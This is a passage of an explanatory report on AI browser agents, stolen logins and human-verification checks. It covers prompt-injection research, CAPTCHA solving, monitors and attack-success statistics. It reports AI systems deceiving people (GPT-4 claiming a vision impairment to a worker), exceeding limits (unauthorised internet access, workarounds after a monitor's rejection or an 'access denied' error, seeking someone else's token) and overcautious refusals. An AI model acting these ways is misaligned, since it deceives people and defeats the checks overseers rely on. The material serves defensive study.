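The survey is only modest reassurance, because the archive leaves out most social media and can't include private emails or calendar invitations, where Zenity Labs planted its text. Victims may also not realise what happened. In the vault demonstration, Comet returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished the task, and a website's records would show the user's own browser doing everything. The risk to an ordinary user today is probably low, but the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the defences would hold if criminals tried harder.

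### Why models follow planted text

Developers tell their models to give web pages no authority. A model can follow that rule only if it keeps track of which text came from a page. The software labels text by source, such as the user or a tool, but the model receives everything as one sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of text largely by how it sounds, even when the label gives a different source.

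To measure this, the researchers took ordinary web text and placed the same passages under five different labels: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output, which includes web pages. They trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal state. Because the words were identical each time, the classifier could learn only what the label itself changed. For a given token, meaning a word or part of one, they then defined

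Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

where h_t is the model's internal state at token t. A high value means that the model represents the text as if the user had written it.

They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 percent in the four models tested, though it should have dropped almost to zero if the models went by the label.

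Userness also predicted whether an agent would obey a planted command. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send away a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The agent obeyed in 2 percent of the trials where Userness was lowest and in 70 percent of those where it was highest.

This doesn't prove that the confusion caused the obedience, since the surrounding text could have affected both. Another of their experiments gives better evidence of causation. The researchers took text that imitated the model's own reasoning and reworded it to remove the imitation but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

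The internal measurements cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may separate sources better. Ye and colleagues suspect that current models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones. If they are right, training will keep lowering the measured injection rates, but attacks with new wording will sometimes get through. That would fit the history of Comet, where each fix seemed to work until somebody tested a different version of the attack.

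I​t follows that a user shouldn't leave an account open to an agent merely because the agent has instructions to ignore web pages.

### What hiding a password still protects

Keeping a password from the model is still worthwhile, because a stolen password can work after the session ends and may also work on other websites. An attacker who influences the agent but doesn't have the password can act only while the agent is running, and only in accounts it can reach.

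Once an agent is signed in to an account, it no longer needs the password, so hiding the password from the agent doesn't limit what it does there. 1Password accepts this as a risk of its Claude integration.

Hiding passwords from an agent protects the user less if the agent has access to their email inbox. An attacker can use an emailed code to sign in from their own computer and stay signed in after the agent has stopped. They can also use a reset link to choose a new password without learning the old one.

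The table applies the four views to the attacks described above. Its entries are judgements based on how each arrangement works, because nobody has tested them side by side.

| View | Codes and reset links in an open inbox | Passwords in an open vault | Unwanted actions in an open account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Brokered fill | No protection | Safe only if the agent can't open the vault's own pages | No protection |
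| Agent holds secrets | A separate inbox limits the loss | A separate store keeps the user's vault out of reach | A separate account limits the loss |
| Delegated access | Safe if the permission excludes email | Safe if the permission excludes the vault | Limited to what the permission allows |

Handoff protects poorly against these attacks because it deals with sign-in, and they come afterwards. Delegated access protects best, but only if the agent uses its limited permission instead of the user's browser. An agent with read-only access to a calendar is no safer if it also controls a browser signed in to Gmail.

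### Keeping open accounts away from the agent

The most reliable defence is to have the agent work where the important accounts aren't signed in. Brave does this in its AI browsing feature, which has been available for early testing in all versions of its browser since May 2026. The feature creates a separate browser profile with its own cookies and logins, so the agent isn't signed in to Gmail just because the user is. The Reddit comment in Brave's demonstration could still have misled an agent using this profile, but the agent would not have had access to the user's inbox.

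The protection lasts only as long as the user keeps the profile clean. Someone who signs in to email there for one task and stays signed in has recreated the original problem. A remote browser that starts with no logins can also accumulate signed-in accounts over a few months if it keeps logins between sessions. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that run inside the user's browser and inherit its sessions from those that start with a clean browser, but notes that some remote agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, could keep logins from one session to the next.

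Agents should browse signed out by default for tasks that need no login, such as summarising a discussion, and users should add an account only when a task requires it. This wouldn't help someone who wants the agent to sort their email, because the attacker's planted text and the valuable codes are both in the inbox.

A browser can also limit which websites the agent may use for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component, which doesn't see the content of web pages, decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. If the user has asked for a summary of a Reddit page, it should refuse to add Gmail. This decision appears to come partly from a model, so it could be wrong, but text planted in a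 web page can't reach that model directly. Google began with a simpler version that keeps only the second list.

Fixed bans are cruder and stronger. In another of Zenity Labs' attacks, Comet read files on the user's computer. Perplexity then cut off the agent's access to local files, and that attack stopped working. Browser makers could also block agents from password vaults by default. An agent rarely has a good reason to browse a vault, since the password manager can fill in logins itself.

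Email is harder to ban because people want help with it. A reasonable compromise would be to block the agent from email during tasks that aren't about email, and from other accounts during email tasks. This reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, since an attacker who can read the inbox through the agent can use the codes sent there to sign in to the other accounts from elsewhere.

### Approval that the agent can't give itself

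Some changes should require fresh approval even in an open session, especially a new password, recovery address or phone number, because they can lock the user out. The user has to give that approval somewhere the agent can't reach. In the vault demonstration, 1Password required the current password before it would accept a new one, but the unlocked extension filled it in, so the check proved only that the browser had access to the password. Requiring a fingerprint or a touch on a security key would have interrupted the attack. So would 1Password's optional prompt, which appears outside the page, where Comet can't see it.

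It is also better for the website to make this check than the agent, because the website's check protects the account from every agent, including badly designed ones. Atlas declined to press the purchase button and then got another assistant to do it. That wouldn't have worked if Amazon had asked the customer to confirm the new address on their phone. Prompts from the agent are still useful. Chrome's agent, for example, asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with Google's password manager or completes a purchase.

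As with push approvals, too many prompts would make each one less effective. Brave avoids asking for permission site by site for this reason, and shows a warning only when a second model flags a mismatch between the agent's action and the user's request. Changes to a password or recovery address are rare enough that asking every time shouldn't tire users.

Short sessions offer limited protection. Locking the vault after ten minutes instead of eight hours is sensible because it reduces the time during which planted text can reach it, but these attacks run while the user is working with the agent, often just after they have unlocked something. Short sessions can even be counterproductive if the website emails a code at each new login, because the agent's inbox then fills with codes. They work better when signing in again requires a passkey or a code from a separate phone.

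Replacing emailed codes with passkeys has a similar limit. It stops an attacker from signing in with a code found in the inbox, but many websites will still email a reset link to anyone who claims to have lost their passkey. Until those websites make recovery as hard to hijack as sign-in, the user's main email account needs more protection from an agent than almost any other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner went further and recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. That seems too strict for an agent that works signed out, but it is good advice for a browser where the user's email and password vault are both open.

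## Whether checks for a human still mean anything when an agent passes them

A website that asks for a fingerprint before changing a password relies on a person to supply it. Older checks, such as CAPTCHA puzzles and texted codes, also rely on a person to complete them, but agents can now complete many of these alone. How much this matters depends on whether the check was meant to show that a human is present, that a particular person is present, or that this person agrees to a particular act.

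Any of these can be true without the others. A thief is human, so proving that a user is human doesn't protect an account from theft. Maria may be sitting at her computer while her agent sends money to an account she has never heard of. Or she may have agreed to a payment last week and be asleep when her agent makes it.

| Check | A human is here | This particular person is here | This person agrees to this act |
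|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Weak evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Texted code | Weak evidence, since software can read messages | Someone or something can read this phone's messages | Only if the text names the act and the person reads it |
| Push approval with a typed number | Good evidence if the agent can't operate the phone | Someone has the phone | Agreement to sign in, but rarely to anything more specific |
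| Passkey with a touch | Good evidence if the key is a separate device | Someone has the key | Agreement to sign in to this website |
| Passkey with a fingerprint or PIN | Good evidence if the agent can't operate the device | Someone the device accepts as its user | Agreement to sign in to this website |

An authenticator code is no evidence of a human at all if the agent's software holds the key.

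Passkeys separate the first two claims most clearly. Under W3C's standard, the authenticator's signed response has separate markers for presence and verification, and a website can choose whether to require verification. A website that accepts presence alone can tell only that somebody touched the key, and that could be a colleague. Verification is only as specific as the device's own lock, so the website can't distinguish between family members who share a tablet and its PIN. The website also relies on the authenticator to report these checks accurately. A physical key requires a touch, while a passkey stored in software requires whatever gesture that software accepts, which is weaker evidence of a human when an agent controls the computer.

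Neither marker shows what the person thought they were approving. The signed response is evidence only that someone agreed to sign in to that website. The agent can then change a delivery address without another touch, unless the website requires one.

### From a hired worker to a ticked box

A CAPTCHA is supposed to establish only that a human is there. In the best-known early case of an AI trying to get past one, GPT-4 asked a human for help. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (now METR), describes the test, which became public in 2023. The evaluators told the model to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account that required a CAPTCHA. The worker did so. When the model encountered another CAPTCHA, it asked the worker to solve that too, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model said it had a vision impairment. The worker sent an answer, but the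 CAPTCHA had already timed out.

GPT-4 acted less independently than the story suggests. Its instructions included the plan to hire someone, a researcher carried out its browser commands by hand, and a researcher also hinted that it should go back to the worker. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, having reasoned just before, "I should not reveal that I am a robot."

Two years later, agents needed less help. BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* (2025) describes a user's video from the week OpenAI released Operator. Operator asked the user to solve a CAPTCHA, and when the user refused, it solved that one and those that followed. In July 2025, screenshots on Reddit showed Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, ticking a box to confirm that it was human and explaining that it needed to do this to prove it wasn't a bot.

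### What a solved puzzle shows in 2026

Results now vary widely between models and puzzles. In September 2026, Lausson reported in *« I'm Not a Robot »* that, by an OpenAI engineer's account, GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). Many of them are harder for people than a real CAPTCHA, though the game isn't a security product.

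That same month, Anthropic published an account of Claude Mythos 5 getting stuck on an ordinary CAPTCHA. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the model had gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing and tried to register with PyPI, an index of Python software. It had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. An account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes it going back over the same images and doubting its answers until the challenge expired. Although this is only one episode, it is a point in favour of CAPTCHAs, since the puzzle held up an agent that wasn't authorised to be online.

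Larger tests suggest that a solved puzzle is now poor evidence of a human. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 types in *CaptchaArena*. A small open model they had trained for the purpose solved 71.7 percent at the first attempt, and two people solved 94.1 percent. Three commercial models, none of them current, solved between 49 and 69 percent.

What a website learns from a correct answer follows from Bayes' rule. If h is the share of visitors who are human, and people and agents pass at rates p and a, then

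P(human | pass) = h × p / (h × p + (1 − h) × a)

Suppose half of a website's visitors are people, who pass the puzzle 94.1 percent of the time, and half are agents using the small model, which pass 71.7 percent of the time. The probability that a visitor who passes is human is then 0.941 / (0.941 + 0.717), or about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent before the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues built their own puzzles, so the rates on live websites may differ, but agents would have to fail far more often for a pass to be strong evidence that a visitor is human. If agents passed only 5 percent of the time, the probability would be 95 percent.

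Making the puzzles harder doesn't solve this, because people fail them too. An article in 爱范儿 compares a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof bin, which has to keep out the cleverest bear but still open for the least able person. It also cites a 2023 study comparing people with automated solvers. On the types of puzzle where figures existed for both, the solvers were right 85 to 100 percent of the time and people 50 to 85 percent, so a correct answer was, if anything, slight evidence of software.

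Checking how a visitor solves a puzzle stops agents more often than checking only the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent of plain puzzles. On the eight puzzle types where the researchers could also check whether the clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt, adding that check cut its success rate from 88 to 24 percent. No model scored above 45 percent with the check. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in the test, so the gap may have narrowed. This kind of check could also penalise people who move a mouse unusually, for example because of a tremor.

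Many websites have stopped showing puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) looked at the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major bot defences on roughly a tenth of them. Two-thirds of those sites used a version of Google's reCAPTCHA that displays nothing and scores each visit in the background. These checks assess the state of the browser and the account, which is at best indirect evidence of who is using them.

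A developer can train a model to stop at a CAPTCHA, but that training doesn't help with the invisible versions, because nothing appears on the screen. An agent working in Maria's own browser might pass one without either of them knowing.

### What the companies tell their agents to do

OpenAI's first rules for Operator were ambiguous about who solves a CAPTCHA. The launch announcement described the model asking the user to take over, so the person would solve it. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), published the same day, has the model seek "user confirmation" before responding to one, which could mean that the agent solves it once the user agrees. The difference matters to the website because, if the user only has to confirm, there may be no person at the CAPTCHA, just someone who clicked "yes" in another window.

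By July 2026 OpenAI had a more cautious rule for its cloud browser. If a website showed a CAPTCHA or blocked automated access, the task "may stop", and ChatGPT could return the page for the user to look at. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen if the task continued. It wrote this rule before the August change that allowed sign-in.

Anthropic has the firmest rule. It lists "bypassing captchas" among the things that Claude in Chrome may not do, even with the user's permission. It doesn't define "bypassing", but the term presumably covers solving the puzzle for the user, since Claude Code pauses at a CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it. Anthropic also makes users responsible for respecting any limits on automated access in a website's terms.

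All of these are either instructions to a model or training, and the Operator video shows that such a rule can fail when a user pushes against it. They also leave unclear what the user can authorize. Maria can decide who uses her password, but the CAPTCHA is the website's check that its visitor is human, and she can't waive it for the website.

### Whether an authorised agent defeats the purpose

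Supporters of agents can reply that site owners use CAPTCHAs to keep out spam, fake accounts and mass password guessing, not to make sure a person is typing. Maria's agent is doing none of these things when it fetches her electricity bill, and she is a real customer who asked for the bill and will pay it. On this view the agent is a tool like a screen reader, and making her click on the traffic lights herself only wastes her time. Some people with poor sight can't solve CAPTCHAs at all, which is why GPT-4's false claim to have poor sight in 2023 was believable.

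One argument on the website's side is that the check was meant for a person and an agent completed it instead. This argument is weak by itself, because people often get help with forms, and the website's operator can forbid agents in its terms, whatever legal force those have.

The better answer is that a CAPTCHA makes it slow to create accounts in bulk. It takes an ordinary visitor a few seconds, but if each puzzle took 20 seconds (an invented figure), a person who wanted 10,000 accounts would need more than 55 hours. Agents working in parallel could do the same in minutes. A website can't distinguish Maria's agent from one of those, and each of them also has a user who authorised it, so if authorisation were enough, the check would stop none of them.

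This argument has limits, because abusers have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs for them. As 爱范儿 points out, CAPTCHAs therefore already made abuse more expensive more than they blocked it. But even a small cost can make an attack unprofitable when each attempt earns only a fraction of a cent, and an agent that solves puzzles for every user helps to remove that cost. hCaptcha, which sells CAPTCHAs, says its own are designed to adapt as models improve. If that works, the cost could last, but the company has an obvious interest in making that claim.

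A concert has 10,000 seats and a limit of four tickets per customer. Maria wants two, and asks her agent to buy them the moment the sale opens. She is a real fan and within the limit, but a tout with 500 accounts can run 500 agents that look exactly like hers. Even without touts, an agent that can wait indefinitely gives her an advantage over fans who queue by hand, and if everyone sends an agent, the queue no longer measures how much anyone wants to go. The site's CAPTCHA is there to make buying take some human effort, and her agent defeats that purpose even though she authorised it.

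The agent should therefore stop and let Maria solve the puzzle. An agent that solved the CAPTCHA itself, even for a single fan, might also break American law. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of sale, and its wording isn't limited to bulk buyers.

Suppose Maria asks her agent to pay a plumber $800, and her bank texts her a code. Scale hardly matters here, because the bank wants to know whether its customer agrees to this particular payment. A CAPTCHA would be useless for that, since a thief could solve it. If the agent reads the code and types it in, the bank will treat the payment as approved by Maria. She did approve paying the plumber, but she may never have seen the account number, which the agent could have copied from a forged invoice.

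The supporters' argument fails here even by its own standard, because Maria authorised an $800 payment to her plumber, and the account on the page may belong to someone else. The agent can fill in the form, but she should see the payee and the amount before the money moves, even if the bank allowed agents.

The case for letting an agent solve a CAPTCHA is strongest when the user can't solve it and the page is harmless. A blind reader's agent probably hurts no one by ticking a box to renew a library book. But the agent usually can't tell why a website has put a check on a page, and a ticket tout could falsely claim a disability as easily as GPT-4 did. Handing the puzzle to the user by default is reasonable for most people, who lose only a few seconds. The library needs to offer another way in for people who can't solve it.

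### Agents that identify themselves

A website that wants to treat honest agents differently first has to recognise them. An agent can announce itself in plain text, but anyone can copy the announcement. The usual proposal is for the agent's developer to sign its requests:

1. The developer makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one at its own web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website being visited and a time after which it expires.
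3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A signature copied from one website doesn't work on another, and it soon stops working on the original site too. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests this way in 2025, and that year an IETF working group began to standardise the method, known as Web Bot Auth.

The signature truthfully identifies the request as coming from OpenAI's agent, rather than implying that a human is present. The website can then let the agent in, send it to a separate entry point or refuse it. But millions of users may share one developer's key, so the signature alone doesn't distinguish Maria from the tout. The ticket seller would also need something like the delegation token that South and colleagues propose, or a promise from the developer to limit what each user can do.

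Signing also does nothing about agents that don't sign. Fortune (2026) notes that bot-detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern of automation. hCaptcha complains that some companies selling browser agents use the same methods as criminals to evade detection, and argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves clearly. That is fair, but as with banks, developers have little reason to make their agents do this unless identified agents get some access in return.

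### Proof that each visitor is a different person

A ticket seller needs to know that 500 buyers are 500 different people, but it doesn't really need to know that a human is clicking. Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to establish that the buyers are different people without revealing who they are.

In a typical design, an issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and that person's device keeps a secret value s. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, does the enrolment by scanning people's irises. For a particular sale, the device computes

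n = H(s, sale)

where H is a hash function. It sends n with a cryptographic proof that s belongs to somebody on the issuer's list, but not to whom. If Maria returns to the same sale, n is the same, and the seller can enforce its limit of four tickets. At another sale or website n is different, so the sellers can't use it to link her visits.

An agent could present this proof for Maria without defeating its purpose, since the seller is counting people and she is still one person. This is a considerable advantage over CAPTCHAs. The tout would have to persuade 499 other people to lend or sell their credentials, which is possible but much harder than solving 500 CAPTCHAs. Maria's agent would still be faster than a fan who clicks by hand, so the seller might do better to draw lots among everyone who applies within a day.

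The main objections concern enrolment. *Proof of Personhood*, an unsigned overview of the field, says that checks based on an identity document and a selfie collect more information than is needed to show that someone is human, and that AI now passes them. It also quotes a judgement that strict identity checks are "insufficiently private for many use-cases". An iris scan avoids the document, but people have to trust the issuer with something they can never change. People who can't or won't enrol would also need another way to buy a ticket.

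For the bank transfer, proof of personhood is almost worthless. A thief is a unique person too.

### Confirmation that shows the exact act

The bank needs Maria's agreement to one payment, which it can get by showing her the details on a device that the agent doesn't control:

1. The agent fills in the transfer on the bank's website.
2. The bank sends the payee, account number and amount that it has received to the app on Maria's phone.
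3. The phone displays them, and she approves with her fingerprint.
4. The phone signs those details together with a random value that the bank uses only once.
5. The bank makes the payment only if the signed details match the transfer.

If planted text had led the agent to change the account number, the phone would display the changed number, because the bank, not the agent, supplies the details. If the details were changed after her approval, they would no longer match the ones she approved.

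Since 2019, European Union rules have required banks to tell the payer the amount and payee for most online payments, and to tie the authentication code to both. Some banks put these details in the text message with the code. A person who reads the message can notice a wrong amount, but if an agent extracts the code and types it in, nobody checks the details. An agent should therefore not fetch a code whose message describes a payment, even if its user has allowed it to fetch codes for signing in.

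Confirmation on a phone has its own weaknesses. An agent that can also operate the phone's screen might be able to press "approve", though it couldn't supply a fingerprint. Maria may approve without reading, as people did with push prompts, and few people would notice two wrong digits in a plumber's account number. Banks can help by showing the name registered to the account and by asking for confirmation only for new payees or large sums. Maria also has to be awake to approve, so a payment at 2 a.m. has to wait or fall within conditions she has already signed, such as the same electricity company and no more than $100 a month.

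## Training and testing agents to refuse the right requests

Most sign-in requests an agent meets are genuine, so an agent that is suspicious of all of them will fail its user far more often than it protects that user. Developers need to keep two error rates low. The wrongful compliance rate is the share of false requests for which the agent gives or enters a secret. A false request is any request the agent should turn down, including one on a genuine website from somebody with no right to the code. The needless refusal rate is the share of legitimate, authorised requests at which the agent stops.

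A developer can get either rate to zero by ignoring the other, so neither means much alone. Both also depend on what counts as stopping. If a product promises that the user will type every password, pausing for the user to do so isn't a refusal. An agent that pauses this way on an impostor's page hasn't entered a secret, but it has led the user to a page where they may enter one. A test should record that as a separate failure.

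### What 68 warnings do to a user's attention

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 sign-in requests, of which 20 are fake. If it stops and warns the user about 95 percent of the fake requests and 5 percent of the real ones, it will flag 19 fake requests and 49 real ones. Only 19 of the 68 warnings, or 28 percent, would be warranted.

The general formula is

share warranted = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × r)

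where f is the share of requests that are false, d is the share of false requests the agent stops at, and r is its needless refusal rate. The rarer false requests are, the worse the result. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were false, the same agent would give about 52 warnings, and fewer than one in 25 would be warranted.

A user who has dismissed a dozen pointless warnings will probably dismiss the next one. If they dismiss half of the 68 warnings without reading them, about 10 of the 20 false requests succeed, although the agent missed only one.

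An agent that misses a few more false requests can therefore protect the user better. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5, when given the official address, leaked information on 12.5 percent of false pages and failed to sign in on 1 percent of genuine ones. At those rates it would give about 27 warnings in 1,000 requests, nearly two-thirds of them warranted. Even if the user ignored one warning in ten, only about four false requests would succeed. Without the address or any advice, the same model would stop at about 264 requests, only 14 of them false. The difference is large, even though some refusals in the test were reasonable because the services were fictional.

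The right balance also depends on the account. If entering a secret wrongly costs L and a needless stop costs c, the agent should stop when the probability that the request is false exceeds c / (c + L). If a needless stop wastes 50 cents of the user's time, this threshold is about 0.1 percent for a bank login with $500 at risk and about 9 percent for a library login with $5 at risk. If 2 percent of requests are false and the agent knows nothing else, it should stop at every bank login but no library login. A matching address can make a false request unlikely enough for the agent to go ahead with the bank login.

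### How developers train agents to stop

The simplest method is to train a model on many situations, each paired with the right response. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a version of its o3 model in May 2025, it trained the model on examples meant to teach "our decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals". The useful examples are presumably those close to the boundary, such as two "submit" buttons, one that runs a search and one that sends a payment.

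The new model asked for confirmation in 94 percent of OpenAI's test cases, up from 92 percent, and in all cases involving financial transactions. It refused every harmful task, while its predecessor failed to refuse 3 percent in two of the three categories. Needless refusals also fell, from 30 to 13 percent, so both error rates can fall together.

These results are only loosely related to sign-in. The harmful tasks were user requests for things such as illicit activities, and recognising those is a different skill from noticing a fake login page. There is also no figure for unnecessary confirmations to set beside the 94 percent, and an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100 percent.

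Reinforcement learning lets the model act and then rewards or penalises what it did. From what Anthropic described in November 2025 and has added since, its training against prompt injection works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web content.
2. Claude works on a task there.
3. Claude earns a reward if it identifies the planted instructions and refuses to follow them.
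4. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models.

OpenAI does something similar with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the aim as strengthening resistance while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks. Preserving that ability is important because a model rewarded only for refusing could learn to abandon any page that looked odd. Too much caution does seem to be a problem in practice, since Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers "caution that builds up".

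Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI tests this with attacks in which a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 percent of them. Attacks from pages and emails are more relevant to sign-in, and on OpenAI's automated test of those, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's source largely by how it sounds, which is a reason to test with unfamiliar wording as well.

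A separate monitor doesn't depend on the judgement of the model doing the task. Operator's monitor checked the current screenshot and paused the agent if it found something suspicious. OpenAI called this monitor the primary defence against prompt injection. That was sensible, because 20 percent of the test attacks still succeeded against the o3 model alone, compared with 23 percent against its predecessor.

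Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two monitors that Anthropic now uses. Detectors called probes scan pages and emails before Claude acts on them, and warn it to be suspicious if they find a likely attack. A classifier, a model trained to sort things into categories, then compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. By default, this check replaces asking the user to approve every action. That should save the user's attention for the cases that need it, but Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate actions the classifier blocks.

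Checking what an agent is about to do with a password or code seems more useful than scanning the page for signs of an attack, because a fake login page may contain none. Software can catch an agent about to sign in on the wrong site by comparing the page's address with the one saved for that login, as a password manager does.

Agents also need to accept being blocked by a monitor. OpenAI tested what models do after a second model rejects one of their commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an "access denied" error or a similar warning in the work environment, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards. But an agent that habitually looks for workarounds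 may respond to a login page by searching for somebody else's token, as Claude Opus 4.6 did inside Anthropic.

Developers can also give a trained model written rules about when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes with and without its confirmation policy.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
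|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the weaker model a lot. It made little difference to Astra overall, and almost none when the risk was sending data to the wrong place, the category closest to giving away a password. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models asked for approval that users would have thought unnecessary.

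Companies measure both errors in ordinary conversation. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Measuring both error rates for sign-in requests would be more useful than reporting another prompt-injection rate.

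### From 23.6 percent to zero

Anthropic has published the longest series of prompt-injection test results for a browser agent. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) reported the first results in August 2025. Across 123 scenarios, Claude carried out the malicious action 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

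Later figures are much lower, but the attacks, the scoring and the number of tries all changed along the way.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Attacker's tries | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in Chrome pilot | 123 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker with known techniques | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
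| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Known techniques combined | Not stated | Not stated | Under 0.08% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Not stated | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | Not stated | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | The same stronger attacks | Not stated | Not stated | 0.3% |

The Opus 4.8 figure comes from an Anthropic help page, and the last three rows come from the company's announcement that Claude in Chrome was generally available. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

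Some of the progress is clearly real, because the same attacks, without safeguards, succeeded about a fifth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.5. But the table gives two very different results for Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. Attacks succeeded 1.4 percent of the time in that month's test and 16.7 percent of the time in the newer one. Anthropic changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method between the tests, which may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from better attacks. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target", and today's success rate of zero could rise in the same way when somebody writes a harder test.

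The number of attempts matters just as much. The November figure is the percentage of attacks Claude encountered that succeeded, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If every attempt had an independent 1.4 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 76 percent of environments. The true figure is probably lower, because attacks succeed repeatedly in some environments and almost never in others.

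In results VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers' success depended on both the number of attempts and the kind of work. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 98 percent of cases after only 20 attempts, so some cases must have been much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A low success rate in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another.

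Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, reports how often attackers succeed within a fixed number of tries. Within 15 tries, they succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0 percent within 15 tries for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The GPT and Claude figures may come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer. The 8.5 percent result would sound far more reassuring as a per-try rate, which would be about 0.6 percent if the tries were independent.

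The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. When no attack succeeds in n independent runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n, which is 2.3 percent for 129 runs. An agent that reads hundreds of pages a week would need a much stronger guarantee, although most pages contain no attack.

None of these figures is specifically about passwords or one-time codes. They also measure only whether planted instructions work, and a fake login page can capture a password without them. An agent that resisted every planted instruction in testing could still enter a password on a lookalike page because the user had told it to sign in.

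### An agent whose only job is the passwords

Developers sometimes divide work among several agents so that only one can see the saved logins. This resembles brokered fill, since the agent that browses never holds the password. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, August 2026) tested whether this division protects the user.

Their team of agents had a dispatcher that assigned tasks, a credential manager that alone could read the saved logins, and five specialists for work such as shopping and email. They compared it with a single agent that had all the same tools. In the main test, the user asked the agent to follow a link in an email. The link led to a fake Amazon login page at a non-Amazon address, and the researchers' server recorded anything submitted there.

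In 241 of 288 runs, the page received the complete username and password. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 leaked them in at least 92 percent of runs, whether working as a single agent or as a team. GPT-5.4 leaked them less often, but its rate rose from 11 percent as a single agent to 69 percent as a team.

Malla and Siby think the warning signs got lost as agents summarised the task for one another. By the time the task reached the credential manager, it was just to supply an Amazon login. The credential manager controlled the password but did not reliably check where it was going. A password manager that compared addresses, as 1Password does with Claude, would have refused in all 288 runs because the login belonged to Amazon's domain.

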